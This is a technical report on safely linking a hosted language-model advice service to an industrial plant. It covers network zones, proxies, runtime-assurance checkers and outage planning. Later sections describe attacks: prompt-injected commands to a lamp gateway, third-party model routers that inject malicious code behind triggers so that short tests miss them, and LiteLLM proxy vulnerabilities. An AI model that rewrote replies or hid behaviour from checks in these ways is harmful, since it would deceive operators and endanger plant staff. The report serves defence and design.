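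CISA and its partners recommend logging every connection to an AI service, tracking how much data each machine and identity sends out, and inspecting both prompts and outputs. They also recommend giving the AI system its own identity in the logs, so that an investigator can tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary machine. The plant's proxy sends its records to the management zone and has no permission to delete them there, so an intruder who takes over the proxy can't erase what it has already sent. NIST points out that OT traffic is more predictable than office traffic, which makes odd behaviour easier to spot. The proxy is allowed to communicate with so few systems that even one refused connection is worth investigating.

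Du and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement at the Advanced Photon Source, with a gateway between AI agents and the instrument controls. The gateway would let agents read a named set of values and write only where a task needs it, and it would log and limit the traffic. They prefer a gateway to checks in the agent's own software because changing the agent's code can't remove the gateway's restrictions. For the same reason, the plant's proxy still enforces its limits if a programmer makes a mistake in the advice application.

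The connection must also be easy to cut off. NCSC advises operators to plan how to isolate one service while the rest keep running, and to test the plan regularly. At the plant, an administrator can disable the rule between the proxy and the provider. The alarms and the trip keep working, and the advice screen shows that no advice is available. NCSC also asks for a written business case that names a senior owner of the risk and records any new dependency on an outside service. That dependency becomes much harder to record after two years, when newer staff have never handled a high-pressure alarm without the advice.

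### Zero trust within a zone

A firewall between two zones does not stop an intruder from moving between machines inside one of them. Zero trust tries to deal with this by never granting a machine access merely because of its place in the network. NIST set out the approach in SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), and its OT guide summarises it as making each authorisation decision close to the resource and repeating it continually. At the plant, the proxy would check the advice application's identity on every request, even though the firewall already blocks requests from other zones.

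NIST doesn't expect zero trust to replace zones in a plant. Many controllers and operator screens can't run the necessary software, so NIST suggests applying the approach to compatible equipment, typically at level 3 and above and in the DMZ. For the example plant, this means using zero trust in the data zone and the DMZ, with firewalls and physical separation providing most of the protection further in. NIST also warns that the extra checks can add delay and that the components making the access decisions can fail. Both risks are acceptable for advice, as long as no safety function waits for it. Shared logins are also a problem, because if the whole control-room shift uses one account, the logs will show that somebody asked for advice but not who.

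### Moving data out without letting anything in

CISA and its partners prefer "push-based or brokered architectures" and recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers where data must cross into business networks. The plant uses all of these.

With a push, the control zone initiates the transfer and sends out a copy of its alarms, so nobody outside logs in to fetch them. A broker is a machine in the middle that both sides connect to, so that they never connect to each other. The staging buffer in the DMZ is a broker for the maintenance notes, which have to get from the business network to the data zone. Without it, one of those networks would need a direct connection to the other. The buffer is audited if it records who put each file in, who took it out and which checks the file passed.

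The plant makes the one-way transfer through a data diode, a device that can pass data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other, with no fibre for the return. A firewall can enforce the same direction in software, but someone could undo this by changing its settings by mistake, which can't happen with a diode. NIST gives the example of a one-way gateway between levels 2 and 3, which may protect everything at level 2 and below from an incident at a higher level. The plant's diode is in the same position, between the control zone and the data zone.

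The alarm server cannot confirm that a message arrived, because the connection does not allow an acknowledgement to travel back. It can send each message more than once and number the messages so that the data zone can detect a gap. If a message is lost, the staff miss a piece of advice, but the alarm still appears on their usual screen.

### How the answer gets back

One-way transfer suits many industrial uses of AI. CISA and its partners describe a hypothetical system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The data can leave the control network through a diode, and a maintenance planner in the business network can receive the prediction and schedule a repair. Nothing has to return to the control network. The alarm-advice service is different because the people who need the answer are in the control room and need it within minutes.

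The call to the model can't be one-way either. HTTPS needs messages in both directions to set up a connection, so it can't cross a diode even to deliver the question. People sometimes call a connection "outbound only" when they mean that the inside machine opens it. The firewall records the outgoing request and lets the matching reply in without a separate rule for incoming traffic. This prevents outside machines from starting a connection, but the reply still brings in text from outside. The plant's connections from the data zone to the proxy and from the proxy to the provider work this way, and only the transfer out of the control zone is one-way.

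An engineer who adds a second diode pointing inward, hoping to keep the protection of the first, creates a two-way connection. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern" when the pair carries API calls and software on the trusted side processes the incoming data. An attacker would target that software.

The plant has two better ways to get the advice to the people who need it. The first is to show it on a screen that belongs to the data zone and has its own cable, so the reply never enters the control zone as data. Someone reads it, decides what to do and acts through the normal controls. The example plant uses this method, which is cheap and easy to inspect. However, it gives the staff one more screen to watch during an upset. It also doesn't answer the earlier objection that bad advice can mislead the person who reads it, because the diode protects only the control network.

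The second is a separate return path that accepts only a fixed form of message. Suppose the application turns each reply into an alarm number, one of 40 causes and one of 25 actions. Each alarm then has only 1,000 possible messages, and a device on the path can discard anything else. NCSC describes a "cross domain solution" for controlled two-way flows like this, and expects hardware to check the structure of untrusted data before any software on the trusted side reads it. An attacker who controlled the reply could still pick the wrong cause, but couldn't send a program or a paragraph of persuasive text. The staff would lose the model's explanation, which they often need to judge whether the advice makes sense. For that reason, and because of the cost, this path is worth building only if the plant strongly needs to show advice on its main screens.

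Du and colleagues describe a working return path that is looser than either of these. At one X-ray instrument, a program on a computer with public network access sends images to a model at Argonne's own computing centre. The results go into shared file storage, and a local server picks them up. Du and colleagues recommend this pattern for heavy computation that doesn't directly drive hardware. A facility can therefore separate the request from the answer in daily use. But the same laboratory runs both ends, so its staff have far more control over what comes back than an outside provider's customer would.

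### Private endpoints

The connection from the proxy to the provider normally crosses the public internet. NCSC regards such links as more exposed than private fibre, and the main cloud companies sell private endpoints as a way to avoid them. A private endpoint gives a cloud service a private address inside the customer's own cloud network. The products are Amazon's PrivateLink, Microsoft's Private Link and Google's Private Service Connect. The plant would join its DMZ to its cloud network through a leased line or an encrypted tunnel, and the proxy would then call the model at the private address. An encrypted tunnel may still run over the internet, so a plant that wants to avoid the internet completely needs the leased line.

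With a private endpoint, the plant's firewall can allow one fixed private address instead of the provider's changing public ones, which removes the temptation to open a whole range. The service can also usually be set to refuse calls to the operator's account from any other network, so a thief who copied the provider key couldn't use it elsewhere. The operator has to turn this restriction on, because creating a private endpoint doesn't close the public one. The operator should also check that the service's usual name resolves to the private address from inside the DMZ, and keep blocking the public route in case the lookup goes wrong.

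A private endpoint changes the route a request takes, but the provider still decrypts the request and chooses which version of the model runs. Private endpoints are available only where a cloud company hosts the model or the provider offers such a connection. An operator who hears that its model is "on a private network" could easily assume that the model itself is private, when it usually runs on a service that the provider shares among many customers.

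### What the design establishes

If the plant builds all this correctly, only the proxy can call the provider, and the provider can't open a connection into the plant. Requests to the proxy can come only from the data zone, and the proxy accepts them only from the advice application. No machine in the data zone or beyond it can send data to the control zone or the trip. An inspector can test most of these restrictions without knowing anything about language models. University Hospital Bonn used automated tests to check such restrictions for its own zones.

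The statements hold only under some assumptions, and an operator would need to keep checking them:

- The table lists every connection that exists. NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the network diagrams and still form part of the network's edge. A supplier's forgotten modem would do the same damage.
- The firewalls' actual rules match the table, including after a hurried change in the middle of the night.
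- The firewalls and the proxy run current software, and no intruder controls them.
- Whoever presents the application's credential really is the application.
- People don't carry data around the diode, for example on a memory stick.
- The advice screen stays outside the control zone.

The last of these may be the hardest to keep. Control-room staff have good reasons to want fewer screens, and someone will eventually ask for the advice to appear beside the alarm it concerns. This would look like a minor display change on a work order, but if it used an ordinary network link, text from outside the company would have its first route into the control zone.

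## The case for treating every reply as possibly wrong, late or missing

Firewalls and a proxy can't make the model's reply correct or ensure that it arrives. Supporters of the third view want the system to keep people safe even when the reply is wrong, late or missing. Safety then depends only on components the operator controls, such as the trip on reactor 2, not on the model's quality or the provider's promises.

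This view is more permissive than the strict one in that it would let a hosted model propose actions for equipment, as long as something trustworthy checks each proposal. It also requires more work from the operator than the second view, because someone has to build the check and decide on the fallback, meaning what the safety system does when the model's reply is missing, late or rejected.

### The Simplex architecture

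Engineers call the general method runtime assurance. They check a component's output while the system runs instead of proving in advance that the component is correct. One long-established version is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed for industrial and military systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve its yield. The line manager didn't want the change, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and the technician who wrote it had left.

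Simplex is designed to make such changes safe even if the new software has faults. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members put bugs into its control software. Sha and colleagues report that the control could get better but not worse.

In this architecture, an unverified component proposes an action, and a simple, verified checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects the proposal, or none arrives in time, a verified fallback takes over. Sha's 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that can't be verified and a slow one that has been. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but can't add, delete or change any. A checker reads the result once to confirm the order, and a timer limits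 how long the program may take. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, and would be even if a person, or presumably a hosted model, did the fast program's job.

Sorting is unusually easy to check, because anyone can recognise a sorted list. It is often impossible to tell whether a command to a machine is correct, so Sha proposes checking only whether the command would leave the machine in a state that the fallback can handle. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can stabilise.

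### When the guarantee holds

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible states as those that satisfy every safety constraint. Recoverable states are a subset of these. If the fallback takes over in a recoverable state, the system stays in recoverable states from then on. The checker may accept a command only if the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. Engineers often ensure this by shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible rate of change and the time between checks.

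Suppose the vessel of reactor 2 is safe up to 14 bar and its pressure can climb by at most 0.3 bar per second. The trip takes two seconds to close the feed valve, during which the pressure can rise by 0.6 bar, and the material already in the vessel can add another 1 bar afterwards. The fallback therefore works from any pressure up to

14 − 0.6 − 1 = 12.4 bar

If the checker reads the pressure once a second, it has to act at 12.4 − 0.3 = 12.1 bar. A trip limit of 12 bar would meet this requirement with only 0.1 bar to spare.

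The calculation doesn't depend on the model, which is the main advantage of this approach. But if the controller waited ten seconds for a model's reply before deciding whether to close the valve, the pressure could rise by 3 bar, and the limit would have to drop to about 9 bar. The checker and the fallback should therefore run on their own clock and never wait for the model.

They also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both execute correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one voids the guarantee. Sha adds that faults in the unverified component must not be able to corrupt the fallback. Running the trip on a separate controller helps the example plant meet both requirements.

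It can be hard to work out which states are recoverable, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as what limits the design of safe switching. If engineers draw the region of recoverable states too small, the fallback takes over unnecessarily, and if they draw it too large, the fallback takes over too late. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks at run time. It uses neural networks to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. Designs of this kind verify a sequence of commands before using it, and return to a stored safe sequence if verification takes too long.

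*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought. One puts the burden of proof on the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, and the other makes no assumptions about the fallback. A chemical plant has little reason to choose the second, because its fallback, closing a valve, is simple enough to verify in advance and the plant needs that emergency shutdown anyway.

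The theory assumes the fallback always works, but a real trip sometimes fails. In the earlier example, the trip had to act once in ten years and an accident was expected about once in 2,000 years. Suppose the plant let a model adjust the feed rate, and the model's mistakes drove the pressure to the limit once a year. Even if the checker worked correctly each time, an accident would now be expected about once in 200 years. An operator who relies on runtime assurance therefore still has to count how often the fallback acts and treat a rising count as a safety problem, even if the fallback has worked every time.

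### Schemas and permission tiers

Recent designs apply the same separation to language models. A simple example is the microscope server built by dos Reis and Dravid, which refuses impossible values however the model phrases or justifies the request. In one test the server refused a command, and the model reported the refusal and proposed a permitted value. In the tests that failed, the model had put the steps of a longer task out of order. A check on single commands can miss this mistake, because each command may be within its limits even when the sequence is wrong. dos Reis and Dravid therefore describe the schema as the lowest of four layers, below hardware interlocks, human approval and the facility's own rules.

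Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, tested permissions as well as ranges. Five language models produced 675 commands in response to hostile or misleading prompts about a smart lamp. The models had no permission to reboot the lamp, and its gateway refused all 138 reboot commands from the prompts that asked for one. Free text was harder to control, because a text check has to anticipate what an attacker might write, while a permission check only has to recognise the command's name. In another group of prompts, attackers' instructions led the models to put unwanted text into the lamp's label 153 times, and the gateway caught 118 of these. That figure may overstate how well the gateway works, since Yang added limits on the label's length and pattern after an earlier run had let every such text through.

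The most realistic of these tests took place on a working machine. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, let a language model write recipes for a machine that deposits layers a few nanometres thick. The model's key carries one of three permission tiers:

- The Read tier allows it to inspect the machine.
- The Recipe tier also allows it to upload and start recipes.
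- The Manual tier also allows direct commands to devices.

The control application checks every command against the key's tier, so nothing the model writes can override that tier. The interlocks that stop a person at the control panel also stop the model. The model worked at the Recipe tier, and after two failed mirrors it used the measurements to correct its recipe and produced two that met the target.

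Penkov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has deliberately tried to break these protections. They contrast this with another laboratory's filter for a quantum-physics experiment, which was tested against 1,932 attack scripts and turned out to have a stage that attackers could evade. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software. However, the team is unusually open about faults and lists 16 defects in the software and its surroundings.

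In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) use a similar ladder for a model that writes programs for industrial controllers. The ladder runs from advice through code and compilation to deployment, which an engineer has to confirm. They demonstrated it on one small machine that sorts coloured discs, but did not measure how often the engineer's confirmation catches a bad program.

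### Where a checker fails

A checker can't apply a rule without the information the rule needs. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of a command to set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute. The command is acceptable when the light curtain, a safety sensor made of light beams, is clear, and dangerous when someone's arm is in the way. A checker that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases. If it follows a fixed rule, it gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. If it answers at random, it still gets only one of the two right on average.

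The test used 15 pairs of cases and four small open models. The command was the same in both cases of a pair, but the machine's state made it safe in one and unsafe in the other. A model got a pair right only if it judged both cases correctly. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell the cases apart, even when given the rules. With the state added, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. Two filters that flag harmful text did no better, since they were not given the state either. One of them, Llama Guard 3, flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock.

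The test is small, the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, and nobody ran the commands on equipment. A stronger model might score higher once it has the state. But the argument about missing information doesn't depend on the sample or the model. Taukoor and colleagues recommend that ordinary software read the current state from a trusted source and apply the rules before the machine acts. The state also has to stay valid until then, because someone may reach through the light curtain just after the check.

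Some requirements are difficult or impossible to write as rules. The deposition machine accepted a recipe that passed every check, but the layers came out about 20% too thick because the calibration data were out of date. It also completed a run with nothing in the sample holder, because it had no sensor to detect whether a sample was there. Engineers could add a sensor once they knew about the problem, but they can't write a general rule that rejects every bad recipe, because they would need to know in advance what makes a recipe good.

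Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a system needs at least three separate checks. It can compare a plan with its instructions before it has any sensor data, but it can judge the surroundings only once that data arrives, and the motion of a machine only while the machine is moving. This is a position paper, and the exact number of checks depends on how the paper divides up the problem. Still, a single check isn't enough, because a check can't use information that doesn't exist yet.

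The checker can block a model's command to a valve, but the effect of a model's advice depends on what the person receiving it does next. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing such advice by turning each reply into a record of the proposed action, its evidence and the authority it needs, then applying a series of checks. If a reply fails a safety check, good results elsewhere can't make up for it. A model can name the right fault and still fail because the action it proposes breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect sensor. It can also pass with an incomplete diagnosis if it recommends holding, verifying or asking someone with more authority.

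ADMITBench so far covers one type of reactor and one distillation column, and Misra and colleagues say it doesn't establish that a system is ready for use or that the system's advice suits its readers. The benchmark's lowest level of authority fits the alarm-advice service well. At that level a model may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest that staff call for help, but may not give direct instructions to operate the plant.

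The example plant could build its own checker on this basis. The application would accept a reply only if the suggested action was on a list approved by the plant's engineers. The list would include "Compare the sensor with the gauge on the vessel" but not "silence the alarm". The engineers should also leave out "No action needed". That reply will sometimes be right, because the sensor may be misreading, but the checker can't confirm this because the gauge is a dial that only a person can read.

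An approved action can still be the wrong one to take first. If a cooling valve has stuck, someone who walks out to compare the sensor with the gauge may lose two minutes they needed to deal with the valve. The approval check can't prevent this, so only the trip remains as protection. For advice, the third view therefore leads to almost the same condition as the strict one, and the plant can't count on its staff's response until it has tested how the advice affects them.

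### How often the service will be missing

Availability is the share of time for which a component works. The advice service needs the network, the proxy and the provider at the same time, so it works only when all three do. Suppose that the network and the proxy are each available 99.95% of the time and the provider 99.9%. If they fail independently, the availability of the whole is

0.9995 × 0.9995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998

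or about 99.8%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the staff would be without advice for about 17.5 of them. This leaves out the application itself and any maintenance.

Independence means that an outage of one component doesn't change the chance of an outage in the others. Components are rarely fully independent, but the assumption matters little here. Bensalem and colleagues use a general bound that doesn't need it. For the plant, this bound limits the time lost to 17.52 hours, the sum of the three separate outages. If the outages overlapped as much as possible, the total would fall to 8.76 hours, the provider's share alone. The assumption will matter far more for a second provider.

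An unavailability of 0.2% doesn't show that the service meets SIL 2, even though it lies within the range of failure probabilities allowed for that level. A provider's server that returns a wrong answer still counts as available, and so may one that takes a minute to reply. A probability of failure on demand covers the whole safety function, including its sensor and valve, and it applies at the moment of need. Availability is an average over the year, and the service can be less available than average in an emergency. For example, a dip in the site's power supply could upset the reactor and take down the network equipment together.

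The average also hides how the time is distributed. Lecture slides based on Sha's work, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time *t*. With a constant failure rate *λ*, this is

*R*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

If the 17.5 hours of downtime a year came as one long outage, an eight-hour shift would have a 99.9% chance of passing without a new failure. If they came as 1,050 one-minute outages, the chance would be about 38%, though availability would be the same. Staff could probably get used to the short interruptions, but they might be out of practice when a long outage came after a year without trouble.

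### Outages and withdrawals

Outages lasting several hours do happen. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API returned errors for much of the day after a routine update cut some of the company's servers off from the network. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for several hours.

A provider can also withdraw its models on purpose. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding assistant that SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes 12 November as the shutoff date and calls this the longest notice the contract allows. OpenAI says it made the decision because it can't be confident that SpaceX will follow its terms of service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models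 from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI served about 5% of Cursor's customers and that the two companies were discussing a resolution.

The notice comes to 76 days. A plant that spends six months testing a model before relying on it couldn't test a replacement in that time, so it would have to run without one for several months. The plant's engineers would also be unlikely to watch for the cause of the withdrawal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reports that the acquisition triggered a change-of-ownership clause. It adds that customers can connect their own OpenAI keys to Cursor, but that this won't restore features such as autocomplete and background agents. An operator that buys its model through another company should ask what happens if either company changes hands, and look for a notice period at least as long as its own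 testing takes. Even then, the contract may not help with a sudden suspension, and the provider will eventually retire old models.

### What a second provider adds

The obvious remedy is to keep a second provider ready. If two providers are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down together for

0.001 × 0.001 × 8,760 hours ≈ 32 seconds a year

Suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that affects both, such as a shared cloud company. They would then be down together for about 53 minutes a year, roughly a hundred times as long as if their failures were independent. The Cloudflare fault was one such cause, disrupting two services whose owners train their models separately. Before paying for a second provider, an operator should find out which cloud company, network carrier and name service each one depends on.

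The plant would gain less than these figures suggest, because it would reach both providers through the same network and proxy. Adding a second provider that fails independently would cut the total time without advice from 17.5 hours a year to about 8.8. To do better, the plant would also have to duplicate the proxy and the outside connection, and use each copy often enough to know that it works.

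The second model needs the same tests as the first. It may word its replies differently, choose other actions from the approved list, or handle the plant's abbreviations less well. If the plant has tested only the first model, an automatic switch during an outage would show the staff untested advice, quite possibly during an emergency. For an advice service, that is worse than showing nothing, since the staff know how to handle an alarm without help. The plant should either test both models and show which one is answering, or leave out the second and accept the extra hours without advice.

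### The fallback at the plant

The alarms and the trip don't depend on the advice service, so the only thing to decide in advance is what the service does when something goes wrong. Suppose the staff have about five minutes between the high-pressure alarm and the trip in a slow upset. Advice that arrives in the fourth minute is more likely to distract them than to help, so the application stops waiting for a reply after 40 seconds.

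| Event | What the application does | What the staff see |
|---|---|---|
| No reply within 20 seconds | Sends the request once more and waits another 20 seconds | "Waiting for advice", then "No advice" and the number of the written procedure |
| A reply arrives after the application has stopped waiting | Logs and discards it | No change |
| A reply breaks the format or suggests an action that isn't on the list | Logs and discards it, without a retry | "No advice" and the number of the written procedure |
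| Requests for three alarms in a row fail | Stops asking for two minutes, then sends a test request | "Advice service down" and the time it failed |
| The provider withdraws the model | Stays off until the plant has tested a replacement | The same notice, and a briefing at the start of each shift |

The application has to enforce its own timeout. Penkov and colleagues found that a missing key, a disabled service and an absent licence all appeared from the model's side as an unreachable server. If the advice screen waited for the service to report its own failure, it might wait forever. Each request also needs an alarm number and a timestamp, so that a late reply about one alarm can't appear beside the next alarm.

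Only one component should retry failed calls. If the application and the proxy each tried twice, a single alarm could cause four calls, and the extra traffic would use up the proxy's request limit during an upset. Repeating a request for advice is otherwise harmless because it changes nothing, but repeating a command may do harm. In the deposition system, a command may already have run when the connection drops, so the software resends only requests to read data, and the model has to check the machine's state before it sends a command again.

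**Last safe state.** Engineers often have a controller hold its last safe state when it loses its instructions, but they must first define that state. The deposition machine had no such definition, and when a fault paused a recipe, it left the gas valves open. For reactor 2, leaving the feed valve where it was could be dangerous, so the safe state is a closed valve, and the trip can close it without any message from outside. In its safe state, the advice screen shows the notice with the number of the written procedure and should never show the previous advice.

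Control-room staff need to know when the language model service has failed, because an empty advice screen could also mean that the model has found nothing wrong. A steady notice on that screen is enough for them, and another siren during an upset would make things worse. The engineers who maintain the service get a separate alert. A test request with a known correct answer, sent every few minutes, lets the engineers find a failure before the staff need advice.

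**Regular drills.** Once a month, the plant could switch off the connection to the provider during a quiet shift and check that the notice appears, the alarms continue and the staff can find the written procedure. In simulator trials with deliberately wrong advice, the plant can also delay some replies and record how long the staff take to find the true cause with good advice, bad advice and none. If they take longer without advice than they did before the plant installed the service, they have started to depend on it, and the plant should have them handle more alarms without it until they are as quick as before.

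## Does a proxy reduce the risk or concentrate it?

Every request and reply in the example plant passes through one proxy, so administrators can inspect, log and cut off the traffic in one place. If they suspect an application, they can disable its internal key without touching the account at the provider. But the proxy also holds every prompt, every reply and the provider key, so an intruder who gets into it can take them all without breaking into anything else.

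Both sides largely accept these facts but disagree about whether the gains outweigh the losses. That depends on how likely a break-in at the proxy is and how much the proxy reduces each application's own risk. Suppose a company has ten applications that call hosted models directly, and each has a 2% chance a year of a break-in that exposes its traffic. The company should expect 0.2 exposed applications a year. A proxy with a 1% chance of a break-in adds 10 × 1% = 0.1, because one break-in there exposes all ten. The proxy therefore lowers the total only if it cuts each application's own risk below 1%, for example by checking requests and removing the applications' routes to the internet. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The calculation also treats ten small break-ins as equal to one large one, which is doubtful if the large one lets somebody alter the advice in ten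 control rooms at once.

The example plant has only one application, so its proxy concentrates very little risk. Without the proxy, the application would hold both the provider key and the alarm text. Concentration becomes a serious problem when other departments share the proxy, and they will ask to, because sharing one is cheaper than running several.

### Dishonest routers on the open market

In the main measurement of dishonest proxies, an April 2026 study, Liu and colleagues found that nine of 428 third-party routers injected malicious code. They bought access to 28 of the routers from Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected the other 400, which were free, from public communities.

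Crosley (2026) describes the method in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post based on the full paper. The researchers opened an account on each router and used it to run a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with a model's help. The agent ran in an isolated test environment and carried out every command the router returned. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a command or the name of a software package to one that an attacker controlled. They also planted logins for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and watched for anyone using them.

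| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS login | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers with triggers were among the eight free ones that injected code. One left replies unaltered for the first 50 requests. The other altered replies only when the agent was working without human approval on a software project written in Rust or Go.

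A short trial would have missed both. The example plant sends about 200 requests a day, so a router with the 50-request trigger could pass a brief acceptance test and start changing replies about six hours into normal service. A longer trial would catch that router, but not one triggered by the words "high pressure". Liu and colleagues accept that some routers may have had triggers their tests never set off, so nine is a minimum.

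The sample is weak evidence about whether paying for a router makes it safer. With one case among 28 paid routers, the true rate of malicious code could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. None of the paid routers stole logins, but if paid routers did so as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time.

Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free ones. The study is good evidence against sending alarm text through an anonymous reseller, which may itself buy access from another reseller that the customer can't see. But it left out company-run and invitation-only proxies, so its 2% figure for rewriting replies doesn't apply to a proxy run by the plant's own engineers.

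Two further experiments by the same team are more relevant to an honest operator. In one, the researchers set up relays with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The relays drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, and strangers then built them into working routes to models. About two billion tokens passed through the relays, along with 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions whose users had no way of knowing that their traffic went through these machines. In the other, the team leaked an OpenAI key in forums where router operators trade access, and strangers used it for 100 million tokens.

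An attacker can therefore take over a badly protected proxy even if its owner is honest. The example plant defends well against this route because its firewalls let only the advice application and the administrators connect to the proxy, so somebody scanning the internet for weak passwords would never reach the login page. The remaining ways in are through the proxy's own software and through anyone already inside the plant.

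### What went wrong with LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM, the open-source proxy that supplied several earlier examples, has had a bad year, and its problems show both ways in.

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, these versions harvested credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers needed no access to their victims' networks, because the victims installed the software themselves.

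Accounts differ on how the attackers did it. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of a genuine one with the same name. Crosley traces it to a publishing token the attackers stole by compromising Trivy, a security tool. The stolen token is the better explanation because the malicious versions appeared under LiteLLM's own name and version numbering.

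The other problems were mistakes in genuine versions. The three best documented are below, each with its CVE number, the identifier security researchers give to a publicly known flaw.

CVE-2026-42271 is a flaw in the LiteLLM feature that lets users test a connection to an outside tool before saving it. According to the project's advisory, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, two of the test functions would run a command contained in the request on the proxy's machine. Any valid internal key was enough, however limited its permissions. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai later found that an attacker didn't need a key if they also exploited a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM depends on. CISA confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw and gave US federal civilian agencies until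 22 June to deal with it. No details of the attacks are public.

In **CVE-2026-35029**, the function for changing the proxy's settings didn't check whether the caller was an administrator. LiteLLM (2026) warns in its April security notice that any authenticated user could change the settings, which might let them read files, take over an administrator's account or run their own code. SEC Consult's *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* also found that a low-privileged account was enough, and ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* adds that even a read-only user could change the settings.

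**CVE-2026-59823** let anyone with a valid internal key make the proxy send its outgoing request, with the provider key attached, to a server of their choice. The developers had blocked the obvious fields for setting an address but missed another field that could contain one.

The security company Check Point described CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823 together in October, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that versions 1.83.9 and later fix both. OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists the fix for CVE-2026-35029 in 1.83.0. However, an operator who stopped at 1.83.9 would still have at least two serious problems.

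Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes one, a chain of three flaws that could let an ordinary user become a full administrator. The other, CVE-2026-84377, is a broader version of the redirection flaw, and LiteLLM's developers fixed it only in August.

| Problem | Access the attacker needed | What the attacker could gain | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages | None, once the operator had installed them | Credentials and wallets | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 are malicious |
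| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Files, an administrator's account, control of the proxy | Fixed in 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid internal key | Control of the proxy | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any valid internal key | Provider keys | Fixed in 1.83.9 |
| Obsidian Security's chain | An ordinary user account | Administrator rights, control of the proxy | Fixed in 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Any valid internal key | Provider keys and other stored secrets | Fixed in 1.96.2 and eight older release lines |

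Crosley checked eleven LiteLLM advisories on 1 October and found that versions from 1.97.0 onwards fall outside the affected range of all of them.

A plant that tests every change before installing it may avoid a malicious update, but it also delays security fixes. An operator who installed each new version at once could have picked up the malicious packages in March. One who tested each version for six months, as the plant does with a model, could still have been running a version with the command flaw in June, when attackers were already using it. A sensible compromise is to keep an approved copy of the software, wait a few days before taking a routine update, and have a short test ready for urgent fixes. The test can be short only if the proxy does very little. Most of the mistakes in the table were in functions that the alarm-advice service doesn't need, such as testing outside tools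 or letting a caller supply connection settings.

### Who counts as an authenticated user

Exploiting most of these flaws required a key or an account, so the risk depends heavily on how many people and programs have one. At the example plant, the advice application holds the only internal key. An attacker would first have to take over that application, which has no route to the internet.

A company-wide proxy is different. Suppose it has 300 key holders, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing a key to an attacker. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one key gets out is

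1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With one key holder, the chance that an attacker gets a valid key is 1%. A flaw that requires a valid key is therefore almost as exposed as one that requires no key at the large company, which has many key holders, but is fairly unlikely to be exploited at the plant. So a plant that already has a company-wide proxy should still give the advice service its own proxy.

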